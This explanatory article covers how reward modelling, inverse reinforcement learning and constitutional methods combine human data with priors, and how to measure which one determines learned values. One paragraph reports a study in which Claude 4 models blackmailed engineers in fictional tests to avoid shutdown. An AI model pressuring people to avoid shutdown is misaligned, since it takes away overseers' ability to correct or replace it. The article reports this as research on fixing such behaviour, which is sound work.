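# Measuring whether learned values come from people or from the learner's assumptions

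## Three ways of learning values and the assumptions each brings

Value learning is any method that fits a machine's goals or standards to evidence from people, such as the choices they make, the tasks they demonstrate or the principles they write down. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots, depend on it because most requests have no single correct answer, and the companies need some way to decide which answers are better. Human evidence is never enough by itself, so the developer also supplies a network already trained on a vast body of text, a training procedure, and a theory (often a crude one) of how a person's values lead to choices. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two scoring models that one developer trained on the same human preferences, one built on Google's Gemma and the other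 on Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The preferences cannot explain this difference, because they were the same for both models.

Bayes' rule describes how evidence and starting assumptions combine. In words, the plausibility of a hypothesis after the evidence comes in is proportional to its plausibility beforehand, multiplied by how probable the hypothesis makes that evidence. With v for a candidate set of values and D for the human data:

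P(v | D) = P(D | v) × P(v) / P(D)

P(v) is the prior and P(D | v) is the likelihood; P(D) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the learner starts out favouring one set of values over another by ten to one, and the data are twice as probable under the second set. The learner will still favour the first, by five to one. If the data are equally probable under both, no amount of such data will change the learner's initial odds.

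In value learning, the likelihood is an assumption too. Nobody observes the chance that a person with values v would make a given choice, so it has to come from a model of how people choose. The word "prior" can conveniently cover everything that favours some learned values over others before the learner sees the human data in question, including this model.

### Reward modelling

Most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Reward modelling makes use of that. A language model produces two answers to a prompt, a person picks the better one, and tens of thousands of such picks become the training data for a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in this form:

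P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A and σ is the logistic curve. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the person picks A. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the network until the recorded picks come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

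loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the network ranks correctly by two points and 2.13 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points, so most of the correction comes from the mistakes. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the loss, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

Developers usually build the reward model from a trained language model, replacing its final layer with a small one that outputs a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write a simple version as r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and φ is the list of numbers the language model uses to represent the two together (4,096 numbers in the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters). People's comparisons determine η, the weight on each number. If training changed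 only the last layer, the comparisons would only set the weights on features that earlier training had fixed. In practice, training usually adjusts the whole network, so the features change too, but they start as those of the original language model.

A reward model only gives scores. To change what a chatbot does, the developer trains its policy, the rule giving the probability of each answer to each prompt. Training for the score alone goes wrong even when the score is perfect, because the best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. Developers avoid it by subtracting a penalty for leaving the starting model, π₀, and training the policy π to maximise

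average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy under this objective is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

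A small calculation shows how much β can matter. Suppose the starting model gives a blunt answer 90% of the time and a gentle one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the gentle answer one point higher. At β = 1, the ideal trained policy still gives the blunt answer 77% of the time. At β = 0.25, it does so only 14% of the time. The human comparisons are the same in both cases, so the engineer's choice of β alone determines which answer is more common. The setting doesn't have to be an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that penalties often make little difference compared with simply stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance.

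### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward and searches for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the reverse of this problem. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed it as the task of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

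The setting is a sequence of steps. At each one the agent is in some state (a walker's position in a city, say), takes an action (turning left), and arrives in a new state with some probability. The reward attaches a number to each state or action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later, so that the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An optimal policy makes the expected total reward as large as possible, so in every state the agent's action must lead, on average, to a future at least as good as any alternative would. Each of these comparisons is an inequality that the unknown reward must satisfy. The learner looks for a reward that satisfies them all, and there are generally many.

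Suppose a person walks past a café one step away to reach another café three steps away, and nothing else along the route carries any reward. If the learner assumes a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the far café must be worth at least 1.23 times as much to the walker as the near one. If it assumes γ = 0.5, the same walk means the far café must be worth at least four times as much.

The discount factor is part of the human model, which is the learner's assumption about how a person's values lead to choices, including mistaken ones. Ng and Russell's formulation allows no mistakes. A common softer version makes better actions exponentially more likely than worse ones, but not certain. With only two options, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry curve. Under either version, a walker who had never heard of the near café looks to the learner like one who disliked it.

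A machine can copy a person well on the tasks it has seen and still be wrong about what the person wanted. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

### Constitutional methods

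A constitution is a written set of principles that developers use to train a model's conduct. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used one to replace human judgements of harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then follows one prewritten instruction to identify what is harmful in its answer and another to rewrite it. The revised answer advises against the hack because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. Each round of critique and revision uses one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and each prompt goes through four rounds. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers.

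The next stage resembles reward modelling, except that a language model, called the feedback model, compares the answers instead of a person. It receives a prompt, two answers and one principle, and the probabilities it assigns to options A and B become the label. Bai and colleagues used sixteen short principles and a handful of worked examples to generate 182,831 comparisons about harm in this way. They mixed these with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it to train the policy. They remark in a footnote that so few bits of information are involved that the bits are worth studying carefully. Where the principles didn't settle which answer was better, the label had to depend on the feedback model's earlier training.

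The first constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, in 2023, consisted of short rules about which response to choose. *Living constitutions* (2026), a comparison of that document with its successor, traces those rules to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the rules DeepMind had written for its Sparrow chatbot. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a document that explains the reasons for them, arguing that models need to understand those reasons to apply broad principles to new situations. Claude now uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible responses.

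This change makes the human contribution easier to separate from the rest in one respect and harder in another. A reason carries more information than a bare rule, but a document that asks for judgement leaves more cases to the model's interpretation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) treats that flexibility as an advantage, since rules cannot anticipate every situation. Developers of content classifiers have instead tried to leave less to interpretation. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a constitution of more than 300 lines for harassment alone, intended to make the document determine each label rather than the annotator's priors. Length may not be enough, because models can interpret a rule inconsistently even when it seems clear to people (*MAC*, 2026).

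### Where the priors enter

| Source of prior | Reward modelling | Inverse reinforcement learning | Constitutional methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The language models from which the reward model and the policy begin | Little in small problems; more when a pretrained network represents the reward | The models that write answers, critiques and revisions |
| Architecture | One score per answer | The choice of states, features and form of reward | One score per answer, in the reward model trained on AI labels |
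| Regularisation | The KL penalty, the length of training | A preference for small or simple rewards | The KL penalty, limits on how confident a label may be |
| Human model | Bradley-Terry | Optimal or nearly optimal choice, with an assumed discount | Bradley-Terry, applied mostly to a machine's choices |
| Feedback model | None, if people label every pair | None | The model that interprets and applies each principle |

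Some of these entries look like technical details but still affect values. One is the use of a single score per answer. If half the raters prefer blunt answers and half prefer gentle ones, the scores can show only a tie, and the disagreement between the two groups is lost. Another is the limit on labels. When Bai and colleagues let the feedback model reason step by step before judging, it gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. Clamping every probability to between 40% and 60% worked better, but that range wasn't based on any person's judgement or any principle in the constitution.

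Starting weights enter reward modelling twice, once through the policy and once through the reward model that grades it. Christian and colleagues point out that a weaker KL penalty frees the policy from its starting model but doesn't address the influence of the reward model's starting weights. Developers sometimes rely on the starting weights, too. *Claude's Constitution* uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text went into its training.

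Lambert's rule of thumb for feedback data is that human preferences have high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not a consistent bias, so more AI labels make the result more stable but no closer to human preferences. Developers are still drawn to AI labels because each costs less than a cent, compared with about a dollar or more for a human preference.

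### Why some bias is unavoidable

No learner can take its values from the data alone. Suppose people have compared 1,000 pairs of answers, and the learner is then given 20 pairs that nobody has rated. There are 2^20, or about a million, ways to choose the better answer in each new pair, and all of them are consistent with the 1,000 recorded choices. A learner that favoured none of these possibilities would have to guess at random on each new pair. To do better, it must favour some of them, such as those that treat similar answers alike, and this requires a standard of similarity that the comparisons do not contain. The learner's tendency to favour some possibilities over others is its inductive bias, the part of the prior that determines how it extends its data to new cases.

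The choice of training method alone can supply a very strong assumption. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to navigate city streets from absolute directions, such as north and east, and were then tested on relative ones, such as left and right. Before training, the model got 80.8% of steps right on the relative version. Reinforcement learning raised that to 91.8%. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates fixed examples, cut it to 1.3%, although it improved performance on the version the model had practised. The task has nothing to do with values, and the two methods don't learn from quite the same signal, but the experiment shows that two learners can behave very differently on new cases after both have learned to handle the same original ones.

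It is therefore more useful to ask how strongly the data determine each part of a model's learned values than whether those values as a whole come from people or from the model's priors. The answer may vary within a single model. For example, thousands of comparisons may bear on whether to help someone break into a wifi network and hardly any on how love ranks against freedom, so the starting model will have more influence on that ranking.

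Whether a model's values came from people or from the starting model matters when a developer says that the model represents people's preferences. One reason to doubt such claims, raised by Korbak and colleagues, is that many well-known studies recruited their raters only in the United States, or only there and in Southeast Asia. Better recruitment would fix that problem, but it would not address values that came with the starting model. A company could consult a perfectly representative sample and still release a model whose position on some question did not come from anyone in the sample.

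Correcting errors also depends on knowing their source. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. They considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training had generalised badly, or the safety training had not covered such situations and the model fell back on its "pretraining prior", expectations about AI that it had probably absorbed in part from science fiction. The first two explanations call for fixing the existing training, and the third for covering more situations or changing the prior. Kutasov and colleagues came to think the gap in coverage was largely responsible. When they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, the blackmail rate fell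 from 65% to 19%. If they are right, checking the human feedback for bad labels would not have found the main cause.

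## How to state the question so that an experiment can answer it

Every learned value depends on both the human data and the prior, so the question of which one it came from has no definite answer until someone names an alternative. An experiment can answer the narrower question of what the learner would have learned if one of the two had been different. The data effect is how much the learned values change when only the human data change, and the prior effect is how much they change when only the prior changes.

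### A two-by-two example

Suppose a developer builds four reward models, one for each combination of two starting models, M1 and M2, and two sets of human comparisons, D1 and D2. An investigator gives each reward model the same ten pairs of answers, each pair containing one blunt answer and one gentle one, and counts how often the blunt answer gets the higher score.

| | D1 | D2 | Data effect |
|---|---|---|---|
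| M1 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| M2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Prior effect | 5 | 5 | |

Replacing D1 with D2 lowers the count by two whichever starting model the developer uses, and replacing M1 with M2 lowers it by five whichever dataset the developer uses. Each effect's share of the variance depends on how far the averages lie from the overall average of 4.5. The averages for M1 and M2 are 7 and 2, each 2.5 away, and the averages for D1 and D2 are 5.5 and 3.5, each 1 away. The squares of these distances are 6.25 and 1, so the starting model explains 86% of the variance (6.25 / 7.25) and the data explain 14%. The starting model's effect is only two and a half times the data's, and squaring exaggerates that contrast, so it is safer to report the effects in points as well.

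If M2 instead scored 1 with D1 and 3 with D2, both datasets would average 4.5 and the average data effect would be zero. Changing the comparisons would still move each model's score by two points, but in opposite directions, so anyone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the comparisons made no difference. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one ingredient depends on the other. Its size is the difference between the two data effects, 2 − (−2) = 4, and it would explain the 14% of the variance that the data explained before.

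This pattern could arise if the people behind D1 mostly chose the shorter answer. M1 might represent short answers as similar to blunt ones, and M2 might represent them as similar to tactful ones, so training on the same preference for short answers would make M1 blunter and M2 more tactful. The effect of the data depends on the prior, so there is no sensible way to attribute part of the change to each.

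Prior dominance means that, for a stated outcome and range of variation, the prior effect far exceeds the data effect. The mathematics does not set a threshold for "far", so the investigator should choose one before seeing the results. The comparison should also use the data effect within each row. Otherwise, two large data effects that cancel across rows would be mistaken for prior dominance.

The definition should include the range of variation because the range can reverse the conclusion. If the second starting model had been a close relative of M1, with scores of 7 and 5, the starting model's share of the variance would have been 20% instead of 86%, even though M1, the data and the training method were unchanged. The percentage depends on which alternatives are compared, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a fact about M1.

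### When unlimited data leave the answer open

In some cases no amount of data would settle the matter. Suppose a reward model scores answers on honesty, with weight a, and on kindness, with weight b. In every pair people compared, one answer was one point more honest and one point kinder than the other, so it scores higher by a + b. If people pick that answer 88% of the time, then under the Bradley-Terry model we could learn from unlimited comparisons that a + b is about 2, but not how much of that comes from honesty and how much from kindness.

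The prior divides it. Suppose the learner starts with independent normal (bell-shaped) priors for the two weights, both centred on zero, with variances s_a² and s_b². Once the data have fixed the sum, the average value of a is

E[a | a + b = 2] = 2 × s_a² / (s_a² + s_b²)

With equal variances, a and b are both 1. With variances of 9 and 1, a is 1.8 and b is 0.2, because the learner gives more of the total to the weight it was less certain about.

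The choice of weights makes no difference for pairs like the ones people compared, but it does for a new pair in which one answer is more honest and the other is kinder. With equal weights, the learner scores the two answers as a tie. With weights of 1.8 and 0.2, it scores the honest answer 1.6 points higher and has an 83% chance of choosing it, although nobody in the data faced such a choice. A developer can introduce this prior by accident. If the starting network represents honesty with numbers three times as large as those for kindness, an ordinary slight penalty on large weights gives the same 1.8 and 0.2.

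A narrower posterior (the learner's beliefs after the data) does not by itself show that the data determined the learned value. In the example, when both priors have a variance of 1, the variance of a, the weight on honesty, falls to 0.5 once the data have fixed the sum. The comparisons carry no information about a − b, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 2 both before and after, so they are not evidence about honesty in particular. The learner becomes more certain about a by combining the known sum with the prior assumption that b is probably close to zero.

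### How Bayesian statisticians check the influence of a prior

Statisticians have long compared prior and posterior to see what the data contributed. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) explains that when the data cannot identify everything, some quantity always has the same prior and posterior. With equal variances in the honesty example, that quantity is a − b. With variances of 9 and 1, it is a − 9b, and the average of a − b moves from 0 to 1.6 even though no comparison in the data bears on it, because the prior ties it to the sum. An investigator who checks the wrong quantity will therefore see it change and may mistake the change for learning.

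The opposite error is possible too. *Discussion on Identifiability and Bayesian Inference* (2022) points out that the posterior can overlap heavily with the prior when the data merely confirm the prior.

*On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models*, a paper on a family of models of the whole economy, proposes a better check, which is to track precision (one divided by the variance) as the sample grows. If the data identify a quantity, its precision keeps rising at the same rate as the sample size. Otherwise it rises more slowly. In the honesty example with unit variances, the precision of a + b grows without limit, while the precision of a rises from 1 to a limit of 2.

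Another approach, called prior sensitivity analysis, is to change the prior and measure how the posterior changes. *Measuring prior sensitivity and prior informativeness in large Bayesian models* (Müller, 2012) measures how far the posterior average moves when the prior average moves by one unit. A value of 0 means that the data alone determine the posterior average, and a value of 1 means that it moves as far as the prior average does. For a single quantity, this value equals the posterior variance divided by the prior variance.

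With several quantities, the simple ratio can be badly wrong. Müller gives the example of a parameter for how rarely wages adjust, in a macroeconomic model with 36 estimated parameters. Its estimate moved from 0.50 to 0.70, two of the prior's standard deviations, and its uncertainty shrank by a third. The ratio was 0.43, which suggests that the prior supplied less than half of the information. Once Müller took the priors on the other 35 parameters into account, the figure rose to 0.75. The weight on honesty depends partly on a − b, which the prior alone determines, so by the same measure the prior completely dominates that weight, even though the weight's variance halved.

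How the investigator changes the prior also matters. Doubling the variance of both priors in the honesty example leaves the average of a at exactly 1. Doubling only the variance for honesty moves it to 1.33. An investigator who tried only the first change would conclude that the estimate did not depend on the prior.

In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) raise the prior to a power slightly above or below one, which strengthens or weakens it. Separately, they do the same to the likelihood, which is roughly like adding or removing observations. If the posterior responds only to the likelihood, the data dominate. If it responds mainly to the prior, the data are weak by comparison. A response to both suggests that the prior and the data conflict.

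Kallioinen and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts body fat from thirteen measurements, with the same apparently harmless prior on the effect of each. Only the estimated effect of wrist circumference responded to both changes. Wrists vary much less than waists do, so the same prior was far more restrictive for wrists and had been pulling the estimate towards zero. When the priors were adjusted to the spread of each measurement, the estimate went from −1.45 to −1.86. Similarly, in value learning, a uniform training setting can be mild for one value and strict for another. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting the prior just until the warnings stop, and say the method can miss sensitivity to other kinds of change, such as moving the prior's centre.

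For questions that data cannot settle, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, split the prior into a part that data can revise and a part that data cannot. In the honesty example, data can revise beliefs about the sum but not beliefs about how to divide it. Giacomini and Kitagawa then report the range of answers given by all possible choices of the unrevisable part. If the investigator assumes that people dislike neither honesty nor kindness, the reported range for *a* is 0 to 2.

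The range is sometimes narrow. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) applies the method to the world oil market and finds that the conclusions about a supply interruption hardly depend on the unrevisable prior. But in Giacomini and Kitagawa's study of monetary policy, that prior largely determined the standard results when the only assumptions were about the direction of each effect.

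Nobody can run these calculations exactly on a large language model, because its prior has no formula. But an investigator can imitate them by retraining the model with one part of the setup changed.

### What to vary and what to score

To learn how much a developer's choices matter, an experiment should compare options that a developer might really have used. In one such experiment, Christian and colleagues crossed two starting models with two public preference datasets, kept the training settings identical, and varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. An extreme change, such as reversing every label, instead tests whether the learner can respond to the data at all.

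Any further training can change a model, whatever the data contain, so an experiment that changes the training data needs a control. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on 1,000 pairs of answers from one field, medicine or finance, that taught them to score harmful advice above sound advice. The control models were trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The paper reports that the preference for harmful advice spread to general questions in the first group but not in the control, so the content of the pairs was responsible, not just the extra training.

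The investigator should choose the outcome as carefully as the alternatives. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) showed that many different reward functions can fit unlimited data equally well, and that this is harmless when they all lead to the same result in the intended use. Raw scores are therefore a poor outcome. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores leaves its fit unchanged, so a five-point gap between two models' scores for the same answer may mean nothing. Rankings and choices between answers avoid this problem. If the concern is a chatbot's behaviour, the investigator should score the trained policy, because the KL penalty and the policy's starting weights also affect what it does.

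The result can depend on whether the test cases are familiar or new. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's initial weights and the sample of text it sees. From each one they trained five reward models, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar held-out comparisons. On summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Some of these disagreements must have been between answers of nearly equal quality. Still, reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, so the pretraining seed clearly had some influence, almost all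 of which would have been missed by testing only familiar comparisons.

Variation between seeds also gives the noise floor, which is how much results vary when nothing of interest has changed. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they gave widely different scores to a single answer about who created Superman. Part of that spread may be the meaningless constant, but Eisenstein and colleagues also found disagreements about rankings.

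Suppose the scores in the two-by-two example vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 1.5. With one run in each cell, the standard error of the average data effect is also 1.5, so an effect of 2 could easily be due to chance. Five runs in each cell would reduce the standard error to 0.67, and the same effect would be three times its standard error.

Pretraining seeds are harder to classify. They are noise to a developer comparing two datasets, but they also change the starting weights and hence the prior. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that copies of the language model BERT relied on stereotypes to different degrees even when they differed only in the seed used for pretraining or later training. An investigator who wants to attribute a difference to the Gemma and Llama families needs more than one model from each.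 Christian and colleagues could make that attribution because the difference appeared in models of many sizes from both families.

### The prior also comes from people

A language model's prior consists largely of what it learned from human writing, so "prior" does not mean "not human". For instance, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained their models on C4, a large collection of web pages. Christian and colleagues note that pretraining text outweighs preference data by many orders of magnitude. When a reward model ranks "Love" or "Freedom" highest, the ranking reflects what a great many people have written.

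The pretraining text counts as part of the prior because its writers were not the people the developer consulted and were not answering the developer's question. Someone who wrote about freedom on a web page was not comparing two chatbot answers, and may have been describing a view they didn't hold. The writers also aren't a sample of any population, since the text depends on who publishes online and what a company decides to keep. Other parts of the prior, such as the network's architecture and random seed, came from no writer at all. A finding of prior dominance therefore means that the consulted people's answers to the developer's question did not determine the value, which may still be one that people hold.

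Whether something counts as prior or data depends on the stage under study. Müller describes a case in which the posterior from one dataset serves as the prior for the next. Pretraining text is likewise part of the prior when an investigator studies preference training, but it is the data when the investigator changes the text itself.

### The order of the tests

The cheap tests should come first, because their results determine whether the expensive ones are worth running and how to read them.

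1. Choose the outcome, the alternatives and the size of effect that would count as large, before training anything.
2. Work out what unlimited data of this kind could determine and what they would leave to the prior.
3. Check that the people who supplied the data give the same judgements when someone asks them again. If their labels are mostly noise, a small data effect does not show that the learner ignored them.
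4. Repeat the original training with several seeds to find the noise floor.
5. Change the human data while the prior stays fixed, then change the starting model, or another part of the prior, while the data stay fixed. Where the budget allows, cross the two changes to look for interactions. With a constitution, the same step means changing the principles and the model that applies them.
6. Trace any effect that remains to the particular examples and training stage that produced it. This is the most laborious step, and there is little point in taking it until the earlier ones have found an effect to explain.

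## What unlimited demonstrations or comparisons could reveal

Before training anything, an investigator can ask what a learner could infer about a reward from unlimited data of the kind the developer plans to collect. The reward is identifiable if the data would determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it to a set. The learner's choice from that set reflects its prior, however many people the developer consults.

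### Demonstrations

Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a constant reward fits every demonstration, because any behaviour is optimal when every action earns the same reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the constant reward fits its behaviour there too. Another reward that always fits gives the agent one point for each action the observer saw it take and nothing for any other. To avoid such answers, Ng and Russell's method looks for the reward that makes the observed policy beat its alternatives by the widest margin, which is a sensible rule but not one that comes from the demonstrator.

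Modelling the human as partly random rules out a constant reward in most cases. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the agent maximises its expected total reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, where entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices across actions. The best policy then gives every action some probability, and better actions a higher one. Under a constant reward, the agent would choose every action with equal probability, so any uneven behaviour rules that reward out. But the investigator has to assume a value for λ, because doubling λ and all the rewards together leaves the behaviour unchanged. Demonstrations therefore determine the size of the rewards only relative to λ.

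Many rewards still fit. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues starts from an observed policy π and lets the investigator pick any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward produces the policy and also makes v(s) the value of each state, meaning the total that the agent can expect from there onwards:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. The investigator can observe π and T and gets λ and γ from the human model, but the demonstrations give no information about v.

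Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom in the rewards. On a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, unlimited demonstrations would supply only 300 independent numbers for finding 400 rewards.

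### A two-state example

Suppose an agent can be in state A or state B, and at each step it can stay or move to the other one. The discount factor is 0.5, λ is 1, and the agent chooses each action half the time in both states. Since log 0.5 is −0.693, setting v to zero in both states gives every action a reward of −0.693. Setting v(A) to 1 and v(B) to 0 gives the actions different rewards. For example, the reward for moving from A to B is −0.693 + 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.307.

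| Action | Flat reward | Uneven reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.693 | −0.193 |
| Move from A to B | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| Stay in B | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Move from B to A | −0.693 | −1.193 |

Under the uneven reward, an agent in A immediately gets half a point more by leaving than by staying. But being in A at the next step is worth one point more than being in B, and the discount factor halves that difference, so the immediate gain and the later loss cancel. In B, moving to A loses half a point immediately and gains half a point later, which also cancels. The agent is therefore indifferent between staying and moving in every state, just as it would be under the flat reward.

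The cancellation depends on the discount factor. At 0.9, being in A at the next step is worth 0.9 points more, while moving to A or staying there still loses 0.5 points immediately. With this net gain of 0.4, an agent with the uneven reward chooses A 60% of the time from either state. An agent with the flat reward still chooses A 50% of the time, so observing the agent at both discount factors distinguishes the two rewards.

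It also settles every case in between. If d = v(A) − v(B), the log-odds of choosing A at a new discount factor γ′ are (γ′ − 0.5) × d, so the observed percentage determines d. Only a constant added to every reward remains unknown, and it does not affect behaviour.

How much data this takes depends on how different the discount factors are. At 0.9, about 100 observed choices would put the estimate for the uneven reward two standard errors away from the flat one. At 0.51, the agent would choose A 50.25% of the time, and the same separation would take about 160,000 choices. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that small errors in the estimated behaviour can become large errors in the reward when the two settings are too alike.

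With only one discount factor, the behaviour does not determine v, so something else must. A penalty on large rewards would give a reward of zero everywhere. According to Cao and colleagues, many popular IRL methods tacitly treat v as constant, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is short-sighted. The resulting reward is log π(a | s), which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a trivial estimator that fits the behaviour perfectly but generally differs from the true reward.

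Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one action in every state, which leaves as many unknowns as facts. In the example, assuming that staying has the same reward in both states implies the flat reward, while assuming that its reward is half a point higher in A implies the uneven one. The fifty-fifty behaviour doesn't support either assumption over the other.

### When a second environment is enough

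The second setting doesn't have to differ in its discount factor. Cao and colleagues prove that two agents with the same reward reveal it, up to a constant, if their discount factors or their environments differ in the right way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run in advance. Write the transition probabilities for each action a as an n × n matrix, T¹ₐ in the first environment and T²ₐ in the second. Then stack the blocks

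[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

for all the actions, where I is the identity matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank counts the independent equations. There are 2n unknowns, one value per state in each environment, and the harmless constant always leaves one of them free.

For the two-state example with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the matrix is:

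| | v₁(A) | v₁(B) | v₂(A) | v₂(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Move from A | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Move from B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The two rows for moving add up to the same thing as the two rows for staying, so only three of the four rows are independent. The rank is therefore 3, which equals the required 2 × 2 − 1, so the reward is identifiable. With three experts, the matrix gains another set of columns and the required rank becomes 3n − 1. If only the discount factor varies, the condition is simpler. The differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, must have rank n − 1. Two actions that always lead to the same places would fail this condition.

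Rolland and colleagues checked 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, and all passed. Random problems are probably easier to pass than real ones, which often include things that the agent can't influence, such as the weather. Adding a bonus for every rainy day raises a person's total reward by an amount that no action can change, so the person's behaviour stays the same. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward when the state includes such a variable, even if the weather differs between experts and affects everything else. Demonstrations are therefore a poor way to learn how much people value things outside their control.

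More assumptions can make up for this. In a model of a company deciding how much to invest, with 400 states and an economic shock that the company couldn't influence, the matrix had a rank of 552 instead of the required 799. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they could identify it exactly. The assumption was true because they had built the model that way, but someone studying a real company would have to justify the choice of those three quantities.

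The test can also fail in practice because investigators usually have to estimate the transition probabilities. Small random errors in those estimates can make dependent rows look independent, so the reward appears identifiable when it isn't. To guard against this, Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin that grows with the estimation error.

An investigator who can design the environments can learn more. Amin and Singh show that an investigator who can set the transitions freely needs only a small, logarithmically growing number of environments to learn everything about a perfectly optimal agent's reward except its units and zero point, unless that reward is constant. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would still look the same as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but the agent would behave the same way under both in every environment. All these theorems assume that the rule for turning rewards into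 actions is known, and the ambiguity is worse for people whose rationality is unknown.

### Which ambiguity does harm

Much of what demonstrations leave open may not matter for the job at hand. Skalse and colleagues offer a way to check. They divide all possible rewards into groups, so that two rewards belong to the same group exactly when they would generate the same data. They call this division an invariance partition. The intended use of the reward creates a partition of its own, whose groups contain the rewards that lead to the same result. Write f(R) for the data that reward R would generate and g(R) for the result of using it. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

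f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

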